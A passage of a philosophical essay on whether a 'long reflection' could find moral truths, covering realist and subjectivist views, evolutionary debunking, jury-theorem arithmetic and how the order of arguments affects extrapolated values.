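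Critics object that these accounts assume a moral truth in order to explain how people know moral truths. Max Khan Hayward, himself a critic of realism, argues in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection* (2017) that this objection would also rule out biologists' explanation of why eyesight is reliable. Biologists say that animals with accurate vision survived, which assumes that the world contains the objects people seem to see. This explanation would fail if people were brains in vats. If it is acceptable to assume that the physical world is roughly as it appears, it should be acceptable to assume the same about morality, where helpfulness and cooperation appear to be good. Evolution can also explain true moral beliefs even if it was unlikely to produce them. A single exposure to HIV is unlikely to cause an infection, but it still explains the infection when one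 occurs.

This seems a good answer to the claim that most moral judgements are false, but it is much less useful for the questions a long reflection would have to settle. Even if survival and pleasure are good, that doesn't show whether World A is better than World B, and our ancestors' chances of having children never depended on getting the answer right.

### Starting with a mixture of true and false beliefs

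Hayward thinks that realists face a problem even without premise 3. Natural selection would have favoured nepotism and given our ancestors little reason to care about distant strangers. Most people now think those ancestors were wrong to neglect strangers, so on the realist's own view evolution often produced false moral beliefs. Cultural evolution also produced false beliefs, since different societies ended up with incompatible moralities that cannot all be right. People today should likewise expect to hold some true moral beliefs and many false ones, which reflection would have to separate.

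Hayward argues that reflection can't lead people to moral truths, at least if those truths are non-natural and so have no observable effects. He considers what people do when they reflect and looks for a step that would favour true beliefs over false ones.

People who reflect on their values may judge one value by the standards of another. But two values can both be true even if one looks bad by the standards of the other. Liberty can look bad to someone thinking about equality, and love for one's own children can look bad to someone thinking about justice, yet most people believe that all of these matter.

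People who reflect may also look for contradictions among their moral beliefs, which is more promising because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. Hayward replies that moral beliefs seldom contradict each other. Someone can believe that there is a reason to produce the best results and also a reason not to lie. These reasons will sometimes conflict, but both can exist. Her beliefs contradict each other only if she holds a stronger one, such as that there is never any reason to lie.

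Finally, people may prefer moral theories that are simple and systematic. Scientists have some evidence that simple theories tend to be true, because such theories have often succeeded, but nobody has a similar record for ethics. Derek Parfit, perhaps the most influential recent defender of non-naturalist realism, thought it would be a tragedy if no single principle explained all of morality. Hayward quotes Simon Blackburn's reply that "outside the charmed walls of All Souls College, there actually are tragedies". If moral truths hold regardless of what anyone wants, they may be messy and full of conflict.

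Hayward concludes that non-naturalists should regard philosophers' theories as no more likely to be true than the morality of instinct and tradition, and that anyone who still thinks coherent moral views are better than incoherent ones should give up non-naturalism. Constructivists, for example, can easily explain why coherence matters, because they think surviving reflection that aims at coherence is what makes a moral view correct.

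His point about contradictions is weaker when applied to the choice of a future. "There is a reason to build A" and "there is a reason to build B" can both be true, but "A is better overall" and "B is better overall" cannot, so reflection about futures can uncover real contradictions. Priya and Tom's two beliefs are consistent with each other, but suppose they also believe that, of two worlds with equally many people, one is better if it has more total welfare and everyone has an equal share. Now imagine adding people with a welfare of 0.5 to World A until it has as many people as World B. World B is better than this enlarged world, because its total welfare is 10 trillion instead of about 5.8 trillion and everyone has an equal share. If A is better than B, then A is also better than the enlarged world. Adding people who are glad to be alive has then made a world worse, which Priya and Tom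 both denied.

This is some progress for the realist, since Priya and Tom would learn that at least one of the three beliefs was false. But they wouldn't learn which one, and that was Hayward's main worry.

Realists can also compare beliefs to witnesses. If several somewhat reliable witnesses give the same account without having spoken to each other, the account is probably true, even though a single witness's coherent story might be a lie. Perhaps a principle that fits many moral judgements gains support in the same way. The comparison works only if the judgements are independent. If one evolved bias, such as a preference for people who resemble us, produced all of them, their agreement adds little support for the principle, just as agreement among witnesses who rehearsed together adds little support for their account.

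### Mathematics and moral intuition

Another realist strategy is to compare ethics with mathematics and logic. Numbers, like moral truths, do not cause anything, yet mathematicians discover truths about them by thinking. Parfit and others argue that if this is possible in mathematics or logic, it should be possible in ethics. Philosophers call this a partners-in-guilt argument, because anyone who rejects moral knowledge on these grounds must also reject mathematical knowledge. Hallvard Lillehammer has remarked that none of the subjects compared with ethics in this way is obviously free of the same problem.

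Hayward accepts that people have mathematical knowledge but denies that ethics resembles mathematics. It is hard to think of a false belief about arithmetic that would have helped an early human survive. Someone who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out would be in danger if they concluded that the cave was empty. But false moral beliefs could be very useful, for example to members of a tribe that wanted its neighbours' land. So there is a reason to expect that evolution made people's mathematical intuitions accurate, but no comparable reason to expect this of their moral intuitions.

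Lukas Gloor's *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* raises a different objection to comparing moral philosophy with fields like mathematics and chemistry. Gloor notes that mathematicians and chemists have accepted ways to decide what counts as a result. Moral philosophers lack these, and they disagree about methods as well as conclusions. A realist may answer that chemistry began as alchemy and that ethics could be at a similar stage. Gloor replies that alchemists did not have a vague version of the modern concept of chemistry. People who think they can glimpse a far-reaching moral reality may be right, or there may be nothing more to find beyond what they already glimpse.

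Michael Huemer defends moral intuition more directly. He argues that it is reasonable to believe what seems true unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, and that some moral claims seem true as soon as a person understands them. He also thinks that moral properties do not depend on anyone's reactions. *Varieties of Objectivity* (Kantymir, 2016) explains this view by comparing being square with being funny. A joke is funny partly because people find it funny, but an object can be square whatever anyone thinks of it. Huemer holds that people can grasp moral truths through the same ability to reason that they use in mathematics, as long as they overcome their biases.

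Huemer is surely right that people have to start from what seems true to them, since there is nowhere else to start. But false moral claims have seemed obvious too. Hayward gives the example of a medieval samurai, whose firmest convictions would have concerned honour. If he had kept only those, he might have lost the beliefs about kindness that he shares with modern readers. Huemer can reply that the samurai was biased, but he then needs a way to recognise bias without relying on how things seem.

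### Why the kind of moral fact matters

These objections are strongest against moral truths that have no effects in the world. Naturalist realists think that moral facts have effects, so people can investigate them by observation as well as argument. Peter Railton thinks, roughly, that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her would want her to have it. What is morally right then depends on what would be good for everyone, considered impartially. On this view, whether people flourish in large or small households, or with a lot of work or very little, is an empirical question.

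Railton also describes how a society could get evidence that it has gone wrong. If it ignores a group's interests, the group's members will tend to become discontented and may rebel. Their discontent puts pressure on the society to change, even if nobody in power has studied moral philosophy. Richard Boyd, another naturalist, thinks that goodness consists in a cluster of things that meet human needs and support one another, such as friendship and some control over one's own life. He emphasises that people often discover what they need only after living in conditions that provide it. For example, medieval peasants could not have learned through debate how much they would enjoy reading.

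If naturalists like these are right, stopping everything to debate would be a bad way to find moral truths. People would need to try many ways of living, keep honest records of how well each one went, and let the people involved complain. These experiments would still be compatible with the long reflection as MacAskill and Ord conceived it, because they wanted to postpone large-scale irreversible acts and had no objection to small communities trying new ways of living. But some of the experiments would be cruel, and an experiment that ran for only a generation might miss the slower effects of a way of life.

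Observation also has limits. Researchers could measure everyone's welfare in World A and World B perfectly and still not know which world is better. Railton's account covers what is good for a given person and requires people to consider everyone impartially, but it doesn't specify how to do this when the choice determines who will exist. Some further natural fact may settle which world is better, but naturalists have yet to identify it, and there may be no answer.

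If Parfit and Huemer are right that people can know moral truths a priori (without relying on observation), argument may be enough to find them. The kind of debate that the long reflection suggests would then suit its purpose, and social experiments would mainly supply facts about what makes people happy. But Street and Hayward think people would have the most trouble reaching a priori truths, so the realists who most need a long debate would also have the most trouble explaining why it would work.

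### What large numbers of people can add

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote seems able to compensate for the weakness of individual judgement, provided that people judge independently and are right more often than not. These figures show how much the majority's accuracy depends on the second condition.

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
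|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | Under 0.1% |

A small error in estimating people's reliability can reverse the conclusion about whether a majority is likely to be right. If each of 101 people has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is usually right, but at 45 per cent it is usually wrong, and adding more people makes it more likely to be wrong. Nobody can measure this percentage for a disputed moral question, because that would require already knowing the answer. It was probably well below 50 on some past questions, such as slavery in ancient Greece, where polling more citizens would not have made the result more accurate.

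Shared bias can make a majority less reliable even when people are right more often than not. Suppose that evolution has misled everyone in the same way on one moral question in five. Each person has a 30 per cent chance of being right on those questions and a 67.5 per cent chance on the others, which averages to 60 per cent, as in the top row of the table. A majority of 101 people will almost always be right on the questions without shared bias and almost always wrong on the rest. It will therefore be right about 80 per cent of the time instead of 98, and adding more people cannot raise the figure above 80.

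The majority would also be large and confident on the questions it got wrong. With 101 people, about 70 would typically vote for the false answer on those questions and about 68 for the true answer on the others, so observers could not tell the two cases apart by counting votes. Adding people can remove errors that vary randomly from person to person, but removing a shared error requires somebody to find an argument or an experience that exposes it.

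### How well philosophers reflect

Professional philosophers are the nearest thing to a sample of people who have reflected at length on morality. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether such reflection makes their moral judgements more stable. They presented pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders to over 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and to two larger comparison groups, academics in other fields and non-academics. In a typical pair, one dilemma asks about saving five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, and the other about saving them by pushing one person into its path.

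The order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to wait before answering and to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or that they were experts on the issue, were just as susceptible.

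These findings count against the view that training in moral philosophy reliably improves moral judgement. They are weaker evidence about a long reflection, in which people would have years to reconsider their first answers and could discuss them with others who had considered the same dilemmas in a different order. Order effects may be among the easier biases to correct, because researchers can detect them without knowing which answer is right. If two groups hear the same arguments in different orders and reach different conclusions, at least one group has made a mistake. This comparison would not reveal a bias that affects both groups equally.

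Philosophers also remain divided after more than two thousand years. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers around the world about their views, and about 1,800 completed it. Of those who answered the question about normative ethics, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which centres on good character. Thirty-two per cent favoured deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could choose more than one view. Even if one of the three is true, over 60 per cent of those who answered did not favour it.

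One explanation for moral disagreement among philosophers is that they spend their time on the questions that remain difficult. They hardly ever publish papers arguing that it is wrong to torture children for fun, so their disagreements attract more attention than their agreements. Also, very few people have ever worked on moral philosophy full time, and Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was still a young subject. This is a fair reason not to despair, but without some evidence that more reflection helps, it doesn't support the hope that reflection will succeed.

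### Moral progress so far

History is the natural place to look for that evidence. Most people today condemn slavery and torture and accept that women should vote, but a few centuries ago most people did not. Huemer thinks moral realism best explains this change. He argues that moral views have moved in a liberal direction on many issues, over a long period and in almost every country. This trend makes sense if liberal moral views are true and people have gradually come to see this. Otherwise, he thinks, it would have to be a remarkable series of coincidences.

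In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise three doubts about treating this record as a reason for optimism. First, modern people learned their values from the societies whose progress they are judging, so they were bound to approve of the direction of change. Second, a different history might have produced equally satisfied people with different values. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Third, liberal values may have spread because they help industrial economies grow, or because countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform.

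They also think people easily overlook ways in which the world has become worse. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals each year. A total utilitarian might even regret the fall in family size. If American women had continued to have at least four children on average, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to exist. Few people count this as a moral loss, but few accept the total view, and anyone who uses history as evidence for reflection cannot assume that view is false.

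The remaining doubt is whether moral progress could continue, since animals and people who might never exist cannot protest as earlier victims of injustice did.

Hassan (2019) points out in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that many moral changes had little to do with good arguments. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and Danish nobles in the tenth century saw that Christianity would bring wealth and some protection from the Germans. Their descendants grew up sincerely holding the values their ancestors had adopted for advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more recent example. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after years of pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

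Huemer's supporters can answer that stories like these explain individual changes but not the broad trend. Hassan replies that a single cause can also produce a broad trend without any moral truths. Following Nietzsche, he suggests that equality appeals to weak people everywhere because it protects them from the strong. It would then spread to more areas of life as they found new uses for it. He offers this story only as a possible explanation, and says realists need historical evidence that argument was the main cause of the trend.

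Some of the best evidence that reflection leads people to moral truths concerns individuals who were ahead of their time. Gloor mentions Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, who wanted to abolish slavery, give women equal rights, decriminalise homosexual acts and protect animals when all of these were unpopular. Bentham reached these views largely by applying one principle consistently, and he could not have been conforming to values that his society did not yet have. This makes his case stronger evidence than the general trend in moral views. Still, it is one case that modern readers have picked because they agree with him, and Aristotle reflected just as seriously about slavery and defended it.

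### Whether agreement would be evidence of truth

Since nobody can check a moral conclusion directly against the moral truth, realists usually look for indirect signs of success, the most obvious being agreement among careful people. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism, long treated as rivals, recommend the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. He also thought that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He admitted that if they would still disagree, his kind of realism would be in serious difficulty.

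People can come to agree on something that isn't true. Hassan describes an experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light in a dark room and asked how far it moved. Their estimates differed widely at first but converged once they had to announce them in a group. Bernard Williams thought that moral agreement might come about for other reasons too, and that even lasting agreement would not show that people had been guided by how things really are.

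Agreement among careful reflectors would be weaker evidence for realism the more likely they were to agree even without moral truths. Suppose someone thinks realism has a 50 per cent chance of being true. She expects careful reflectors to agree with a probability of 60 per cent if there are moral truths and 20 per cent if there are none. If they do agree, her confidence in realism should rise to 75 per cent. But if she thinks a shared human psychology would make agreement 50 per cent likely even without moral truths, her confidence should rise only to about 55 per cent.

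The same calculation helps with a dispute between Huemer and Hassan. Huemer says anti-realists "can't have it both ways", because if disagreement is evidence against realism, agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan denies that the two cases are symmetrical, since agreement has many other possible causes. Huemer is right that the two outcomes must count in opposite directions, because an outcome can count against a theory only if its absence counts in favour. But one can count much more than the other, and in the second example disagreement would lower her confidence only to about 44 per cent. If agreement were equally likely with or without moral truths, neither outcome would be evidence for or against realism.

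Gloor, who is an anti-realist, would take agreement among expert reflectors more seriously than many of his fellow anti-realists. He nevertheless lists three objections to treating it as proof of realism:

- It is unclear who counts as a sophisticated reasoner or what conditions count as ideal, and small differences in the answers might determine whether people agree.
- The experts might agree because they happen to have the same subjective values.
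- What seems self-evident changes over time, so experts born in the seventeenth century might have agreed on something else.

Gloor has a partial answer to each. Agreement that held under many different definitions of "ideal" would still be impressive. Experts who merely shared the same values would at least have discovered something important about where reflection leads people like them. As for earlier centuries, he thinks morality involves a degree of impartiality, so people who did not try to be impartial were answering a different question. This last answer is risky for a realist to use, because anyone can produce agreement by deciding that those who disagree are talking about something else, and the people excluded might have been right about morality.

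Agreement would be the strongest evidence of moral truths if it came from reflectors who had as little as possible in common. *Could We Find Evidence for Moral Realism*, a post on the EA Forum, imagines asking aliens and AI systems whether they have reached the same moral views as humans. It also anticipates the objection that AI systems learned from human writing and that evolution might have affected all living things in similar ways. A realist doesn't have to expect agreement even among such different reflectors. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* observes that a realist and an anti-realist could both predict that human values will never converge, and the realist could still insist that one set of them is true. But she would then have to explain how anyone could find out which one, and a longer reflection would not obviously help.

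## Extrapolating one person's values when there are no independent moral truths

Anti-realists have to say what reflection is for and how it could go wrong, even though they don't have to explain how it could lead people to independent moral truths. The simplest case is one person reflecting alone. Suppose that moral realism is false and that Marta cares far more about preventing suffering than about anything else a future might contain. She wants to know what she really values before she helps to choose a future.

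### Mistakes people make by their own standards

Many desires depend on false beliefs. Loeb (1995) points out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that a thirsty person stops wanting the liquid in a glass when she learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged may stop wanting it on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Both people can regard the change as an improvement without discovering a moral truth.

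The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has described idealising subjectivism as roughly his best guess about metaethics, gives a longer list of mistakes that the view can explain:

- Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot that mischievous aliens built.
- Betty feels passionately about a cause and would lose interest if she realised that she mostly wanted to impress her friend Beatrice.
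- Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. If he vividly imagined the lives that the money could save from malaria, he would donate it.
- Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She will pay a little for each swap of holiday tickets until she holds the ticket she started with and has less money.
- Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't want that.

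Carlsmith observes that only Alfred's case is a straightforward mistake about how to get what he wants. Alfred wants to make a conscious animal happy, and taking the robot to the park won't do that. Harriet has cruel desires and also wants to be rid of them, and no fact about the world determines which should give way. Most people would side with her wish to be rid of them, but they need a reason that doesn't assume cruelty is bad. Much of the appeal of extrapolation comes from correcting mistakes like Alfred's, though most of the difficulty is in resolving conflicts like Harriet's.

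### Ideal advisors

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea of extrapolated values to John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which one people would prefer if they were fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick later suggested that "good" might refer to what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. In the late twentieth century, several philosophers developed this suggestion into full theories, which often use an imaginary advisor.

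Peter Railton's advisor is a fully informed version of the person who needs advice. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. The informed Lonnie has no use for a map, for example, but he would want the actual Lonnie to carry one.

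David Lewis put more emphasis on imagination. In his account, something is a value for us if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully and vividly as possible, which doesn't require knowing every fact. Michael Smith, who put more emphasis on rationality, holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. For him, being fully rational includes having a coherent and unified set of desires. Unlike most subjectivists, he also expects all fully rational people to want the same things.

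Not all of these philosophers call themselves anti-realists. Railton, for example, is a naturalist realist. But on his account, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie would value, so an anti-realist can adopt it without the rest of his moral theory.

Ideal-advisor theories mostly concern what is good for the person who gets the advice. Someone choosing a future also has wishes for other people, and Carlsmith's definition of idealising subjectivism covers these wishes as well as her own good. On this definition, something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have a favourable attitude towards it after some process of idealisation. Realists could accept the definition if it left out "and because", since a fully informed Marta might oppose suffering because she could see that it is bad.

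### How to extrapolate Marta's values

An extrapolation of Marta's values would involve at least six steps, each of which requires a decision.

1. *Fix the starting values.* Marta's principles, wishes and habits conflict, and she would answer questions about them differently when she was tired. Somebody has to decide which of these to include and whether a passing mood counts.
2. *Remove false beliefs.* She may believe that fish feel nothing, or that people who become paralysed are miserable for the rest of their lives. Correcting beliefs like these is the least controversial step.
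3. *Add experience.* Marta has never had a kidney stone or raised a child, and both might affect how she weighs suffering against everything else. No human life has room for every relevant experience, so either somebody selects some of them or Marta's idealised self has to be very unlike a human.
4. *Choose the order of arguments.* She can't consider every argument at once, and an argument that she hears early may influence how she understands the later ones.
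5. *Choose a stopping rule.* The process could end after a fixed time, or when her views have not changed for a hundred years, or when she says that she has finished. A fixed limit might catch her in the middle of changing her mind, while the other two rules might stop her when she was merely bored.
6. *Read off the result.* What she says at the end may differ from what she would choose, and what she wants for herself may differ from what she would advise the original Marta to want.

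A subjectivist has to make these decisions without a moral truth T to aim at, and this changes the task in three ways.

A realist hopes that good reflection will reduce the influence of people's starting values, which are mostly an accident of birth. A subjectivist wants to extrapolate from those values, and would reject a procedure that led everyone to the same values by ignoring where they started. Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written the goal of making paperclips into a particular slot in its design. Anyone could learn what Clippy values by reading the slot. People have no such slot, so subjectivists want extrapolation to produce the coherent goal that one would have contained. They therefore can't just require a procedure to leave Marta's values unchanged, because its outcome determines what her values are.

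**A hypothetical procedure may replace an actual debate.** If value depends on what Marta would conclude, a sufficiently good prediction of her conclusion would be enough, without waiting for her to reach it. Realists could use the same prediction, but only as evidence about T. Marta might still have reasons to do the thinking herself, for example because she values making up her own mind, or because reading the prediction could change what she would later think.

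**Changes need her endorsement.** For a realist, a change that brings Marta closer to T is an improvement even if it would have horrified her beforehand. For a subjectivist, the new values must have some connection to the person she was when she began. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may decide not to read it, even though she would think, after reading it, that it had improved her understanding.

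Her approval after reading the novel proves little, because successful brainwashing would produce the same approval. Requiring her to approve the new values beforehand would prevent the novel from converting her, but it would also prevent her from learning anything that surprised her. A compromise is to move in small steps, with each version of Marta approving the next. But ninety steps of 0.01 could take the weight she puts on preventing suffering from 0.9 to zero.

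Another suggestion is to exclude methods of persuasion that would work equally well for any conclusion. This would rule out hypnosis, but it would also rule out the way people become attached to whichever town they grew up in, which hardly anyone considers manipulation. The test would not exclude the novel if its content is what converts people.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

David Sobel defends subjectivism, but he also raised one of the main objections to it. In 1994 he argued that nobody could know what all of her possible lives would be like. His best-known example is a first kiss. A person could have had her first kiss with any of many people, but an advisor who has experienced one of these kisses can't experience another as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

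*Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of his argument with replies, distinguishes two ways to give an advisor the experience. A serial advisor lives one life after another and remembers them all, so her memories affect how she experiences each new life. An advisor with amnesia forgets each life before starting the next. She can experience a first kiss as new in every life, but her verdicts at different times may conflict, and somebody would have to decide how to combine them.

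Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that some choices determine what kind of person the chooser will become. Her examples include choosing between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business. In his review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor trying to appreciate both lives from the inside would have to keep changing character so completely that she had no stable point of view from which to prefer either.

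Marta would face this problem too. While in agony, she might think no amount of joy could make up for it, and during the happiest hour of her life she might find that thought absurd. If she weighed suffering at 0.99 in the first state and 0.3 in the second, she could not work out how much authority to give each state just by remembering both.

Defenders of idealisation have several replies. *Against utilitarianism* describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who would have the advisor compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People seem to do this in ordinary life, as when someone prefers one ice cream to another but can't recall either exactly. In another thesis, Anton Tupa thinks an advisor could judge a life well without taking up its point of view. Norlin suggests asking only for information the actual person is capable of having, which would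 avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's objections.

Norlin's suggestion seems right for choosing a career. It works less well for choosing among futures that could contain experiences far beyond human capacities, because a limit based on what Marta can understand would exclude much of what the choice is about. Removing the limit may be no better. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that idealisation removes play a fundamental role in how people come to value things.

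Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He says the point of them is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain it to a human. He also says that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious or has become an alien.

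Rosati raises the same worry about a more ordinary advisor. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. An advisor needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but someone without empathy may not care what such an advisor wants. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless person would like to be kinder, the empathetic advisor's advice is relevant to something she already cares about. This is a good answer for people who have such ideals, but it doesn't help with galaxy Joe, whose values may have no connection with any ideal that Carlsmith now has.

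### Enoch's question

David Enoch, a realist, asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what reason a subjectivist could have to correct people's attitudes before consulting them. He compares this to checking a watch's batteries, which people do because the watch could show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be as good as any other. Likewise, if Marta's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, it is unclear why she should improve them first.

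Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They could say that people's actual desires determine value, which fits the idea that value comes from the person but implies that the thirsty person benefits from drinking poison. Or they could appeal to idealised desires, which give more plausible answers. But choosing a theory because it gives the right answers seems ad hoc unless something else makes those answers right.

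In a 2009 reply to Enoch, Sobel agrees that idealisation aims to get some facts right, but says that these are facts about what an option would be like, not facts about value. Someone comparing flavours of ice cream might clean her palate between tastes and vary the order, so that the toothpaste she used that morning doesn't affect the result. She can do this without anyone deciding in advance which flavour she ought to like best. Sobel adds that a desire for something under a false impression of it isn't quite a desire for the thing as it is. When he says that a person wants an option in the relevant sense, he means that she would still want it if she understood it accurately.

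He also rejects Enoch's assumption that subjectivists would naturally base a person's good on her actual desires. Subjectivists want a person's good to suit her and not to seem imposed from outside. Somebody who has never tasted butter pecan ice cream may have no desire for it, but if she would love it, telling her to try some doesn't impose anything alien on her. People likewise ask locals about restaurants to find out what they would enjoy.

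Enoch maintained the objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel. But he had already allowed in 2005 that subjectivists are in a better position if they propose to revise ordinary moral thought instead of describing it. Many subjectivists propose this, so his argument is less damaging to subjectivism than it first appears.

Sobel's answer justifies removing Marta's false beliefs and giving her more experience, but it is much less clear that it justifies the remaining steps. The ice cream test works because there is a fact about how each flavour tastes to someone with a clean palate. Nobody comes to a moral argument with the equivalent of a clean palate, since people understand each argument in terms of what they already think. Empathy, calm and consistency raise a similar question. Carlsmith asks why a subjectivist should trust what Marta wants when she is calm more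 than what she wants when she is agitated, if she understands her options equally well in both states.

### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose Marta has all the relevant facts, still gives preventing suffering a weight of 0.9, and has two arguments left to consider. One is that giving pleasure to some people can't make up for the agony of others. The other is that people often accept great pain for something they love, as mountaineers and mothers do, so good things can outweigh suffering. Suppose the argument about agony supports a weight of 0.9 and the argument about mountaineers supports 0.4.

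Suppose also that the first argument moves her three-quarters of the way from her current view to the one it supports. The second moves her only a fifth of the way, because by then she has a settled way of thinking about the question.

| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agony, then mountaineers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mountaineers, then agony | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.6 |

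If she hears about agony first, she treats the mountaineers as a special case because they chose their pain. If she hears about the mountaineers first, she comes to see suffering as one downside among others, and the argument about agony only partly changes her mind. A subjectivist still has to explain which order is right.

An ideal reasoner who ignored the order of the arguments would still have to give each one a particular weight, and Marta is trying to find out how much weight they deserve. Averaging the two endpoints gives 0.7, but this average isn't neutral, because it depends on how the arguments are counted. Suppose we count the argument about mountaineers as two arguments, one about mountaineers and one about mothers, each supporting 0.4. If every argument after the first moves her a fifth of the way, the average over all six possible orders is 0.62, even though the content of the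 arguments hasn't changed.

Marta might instead let a further idealised version of herself choose the order, but each version may recommend the order that produced her. The Marta who ended at 0.8 may say she was right to consider the worst suffering first, because easier cases could have made her complacent, while the Marta who ended at 0.6 may say she was right to begin with familiar choices, because horror could have distorted her judgement.

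To decide between them, a third Marta could consider the arguments for starting with extreme cases and for starting with familiar ones. She would have to consider these in some order too, and if the order affected her answer, a fourth Marta would have to choose the order. Carlsmith compares this kind of circularity to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best voting rule.

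Marta could stop the regress by relying on the procedure she actually prefers now, but Carlsmith sees problems with this too. She may have no settled preference about procedures, or one that depends on the weather and what she had for breakfast. If she does have one, it isn't obvious why it should override her other values. She could also be wrong about it. If a procedure she had always trusted told her to give up something she loved, she might reasonably stop trusting it.

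Accepting any procedure that would approve of itself is too permissive. Someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing. A longer procedure doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of Marta think for a thousand years and check each other's reasoning, she can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or why they don't have a billion years. Practical limits don't answer her question, because the ideal procedure has to define what is valuable for her. If a better procedure gave a different answer, it would show that the first had been mistaken.

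Carlsmith considers two replies on behalf of idealising subjectivists. The more optimistic is that, with enough time and arguments, the effects of order could fade and most reasonable procedures could lead Marta to about the same place. This is an empirical claim about human psychology that may be true of some people and not others. The other reply is to tolerate some vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs a bald person has. Similarly, idealised values can be vague and still settle some questions, since none of Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves wants to spend eternity eating bricks.

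How much vagueness Marta can tolerate depends on the choice she faces. Suppose each future gets one score for preventing suffering and another for everything else, and she combines the scores using the relative weight she gives them.

| Choice | Future | Preventing suffering | Everything else | Value at 0.8 | Value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| First | Q | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
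| Second | V | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Second | W | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

In the first choice, both versions of Marta prefer P to Q, so she doesn't need to know which is the real one. In the second, the version at 0.8 prefers V and the version at 0.6 prefers W. Extrapolation can therefore rule out many futures for her without helping her choose between those that remain.

### Values that a person has not settled

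Lukas Gloor thinks people often expect too much from better conditions for reflection. He divides a reflection procedure into an environment and a strategy. The environment contains the options available to a person, such as unlimited time, experiments and an AI assistant that answers questions. The strategy is how she uses them, including which questions she asks and when she stops. Gloor expects people in a good environment to face much the same kind of difficult judgement that they face now, only with more information, though they may assume that the right answers will stand out.

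Gloor describes strategies as more or less open-minded. Someone with a very open-minded strategy learns as much as possible and puts off forming convictions, by which he means views that she protects against later change. Someone with a very conservative strategy has already made up her mind. Gloor advises nearly everyone to avoid both extremes. An open-minded person still has to form convictions eventually if she wants an answer. A realist can wait until she knows enough to recognise the truth, but without moral truths there is no obvious time to form them.

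If she never forms convictions, or forms different ones depending on small details of the procedure, her values are under-defined. By this Gloor means that even all the facts about her beliefs and psychology don't pick out one set of values as hers. He compares this with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and somebody who wants to be fit may not yet prefer one kind of fitness to the other. She could learn how to train for either race by studying physiology, but that wouldn't determine which one she should enter.

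Gloor thinks it can be fine for a person's values to be under-defined. She may understand her options perfectly and be content to leave some questions open. The problem arises when she would have reflected differently if she had noticed her own assumptions. For example, Marta might avoid taking a position on population ethics because she believes experts will one day find the moral truth about it. If she later becomes an anti-realist, she may regret having suppressed a conviction she was ready to form.

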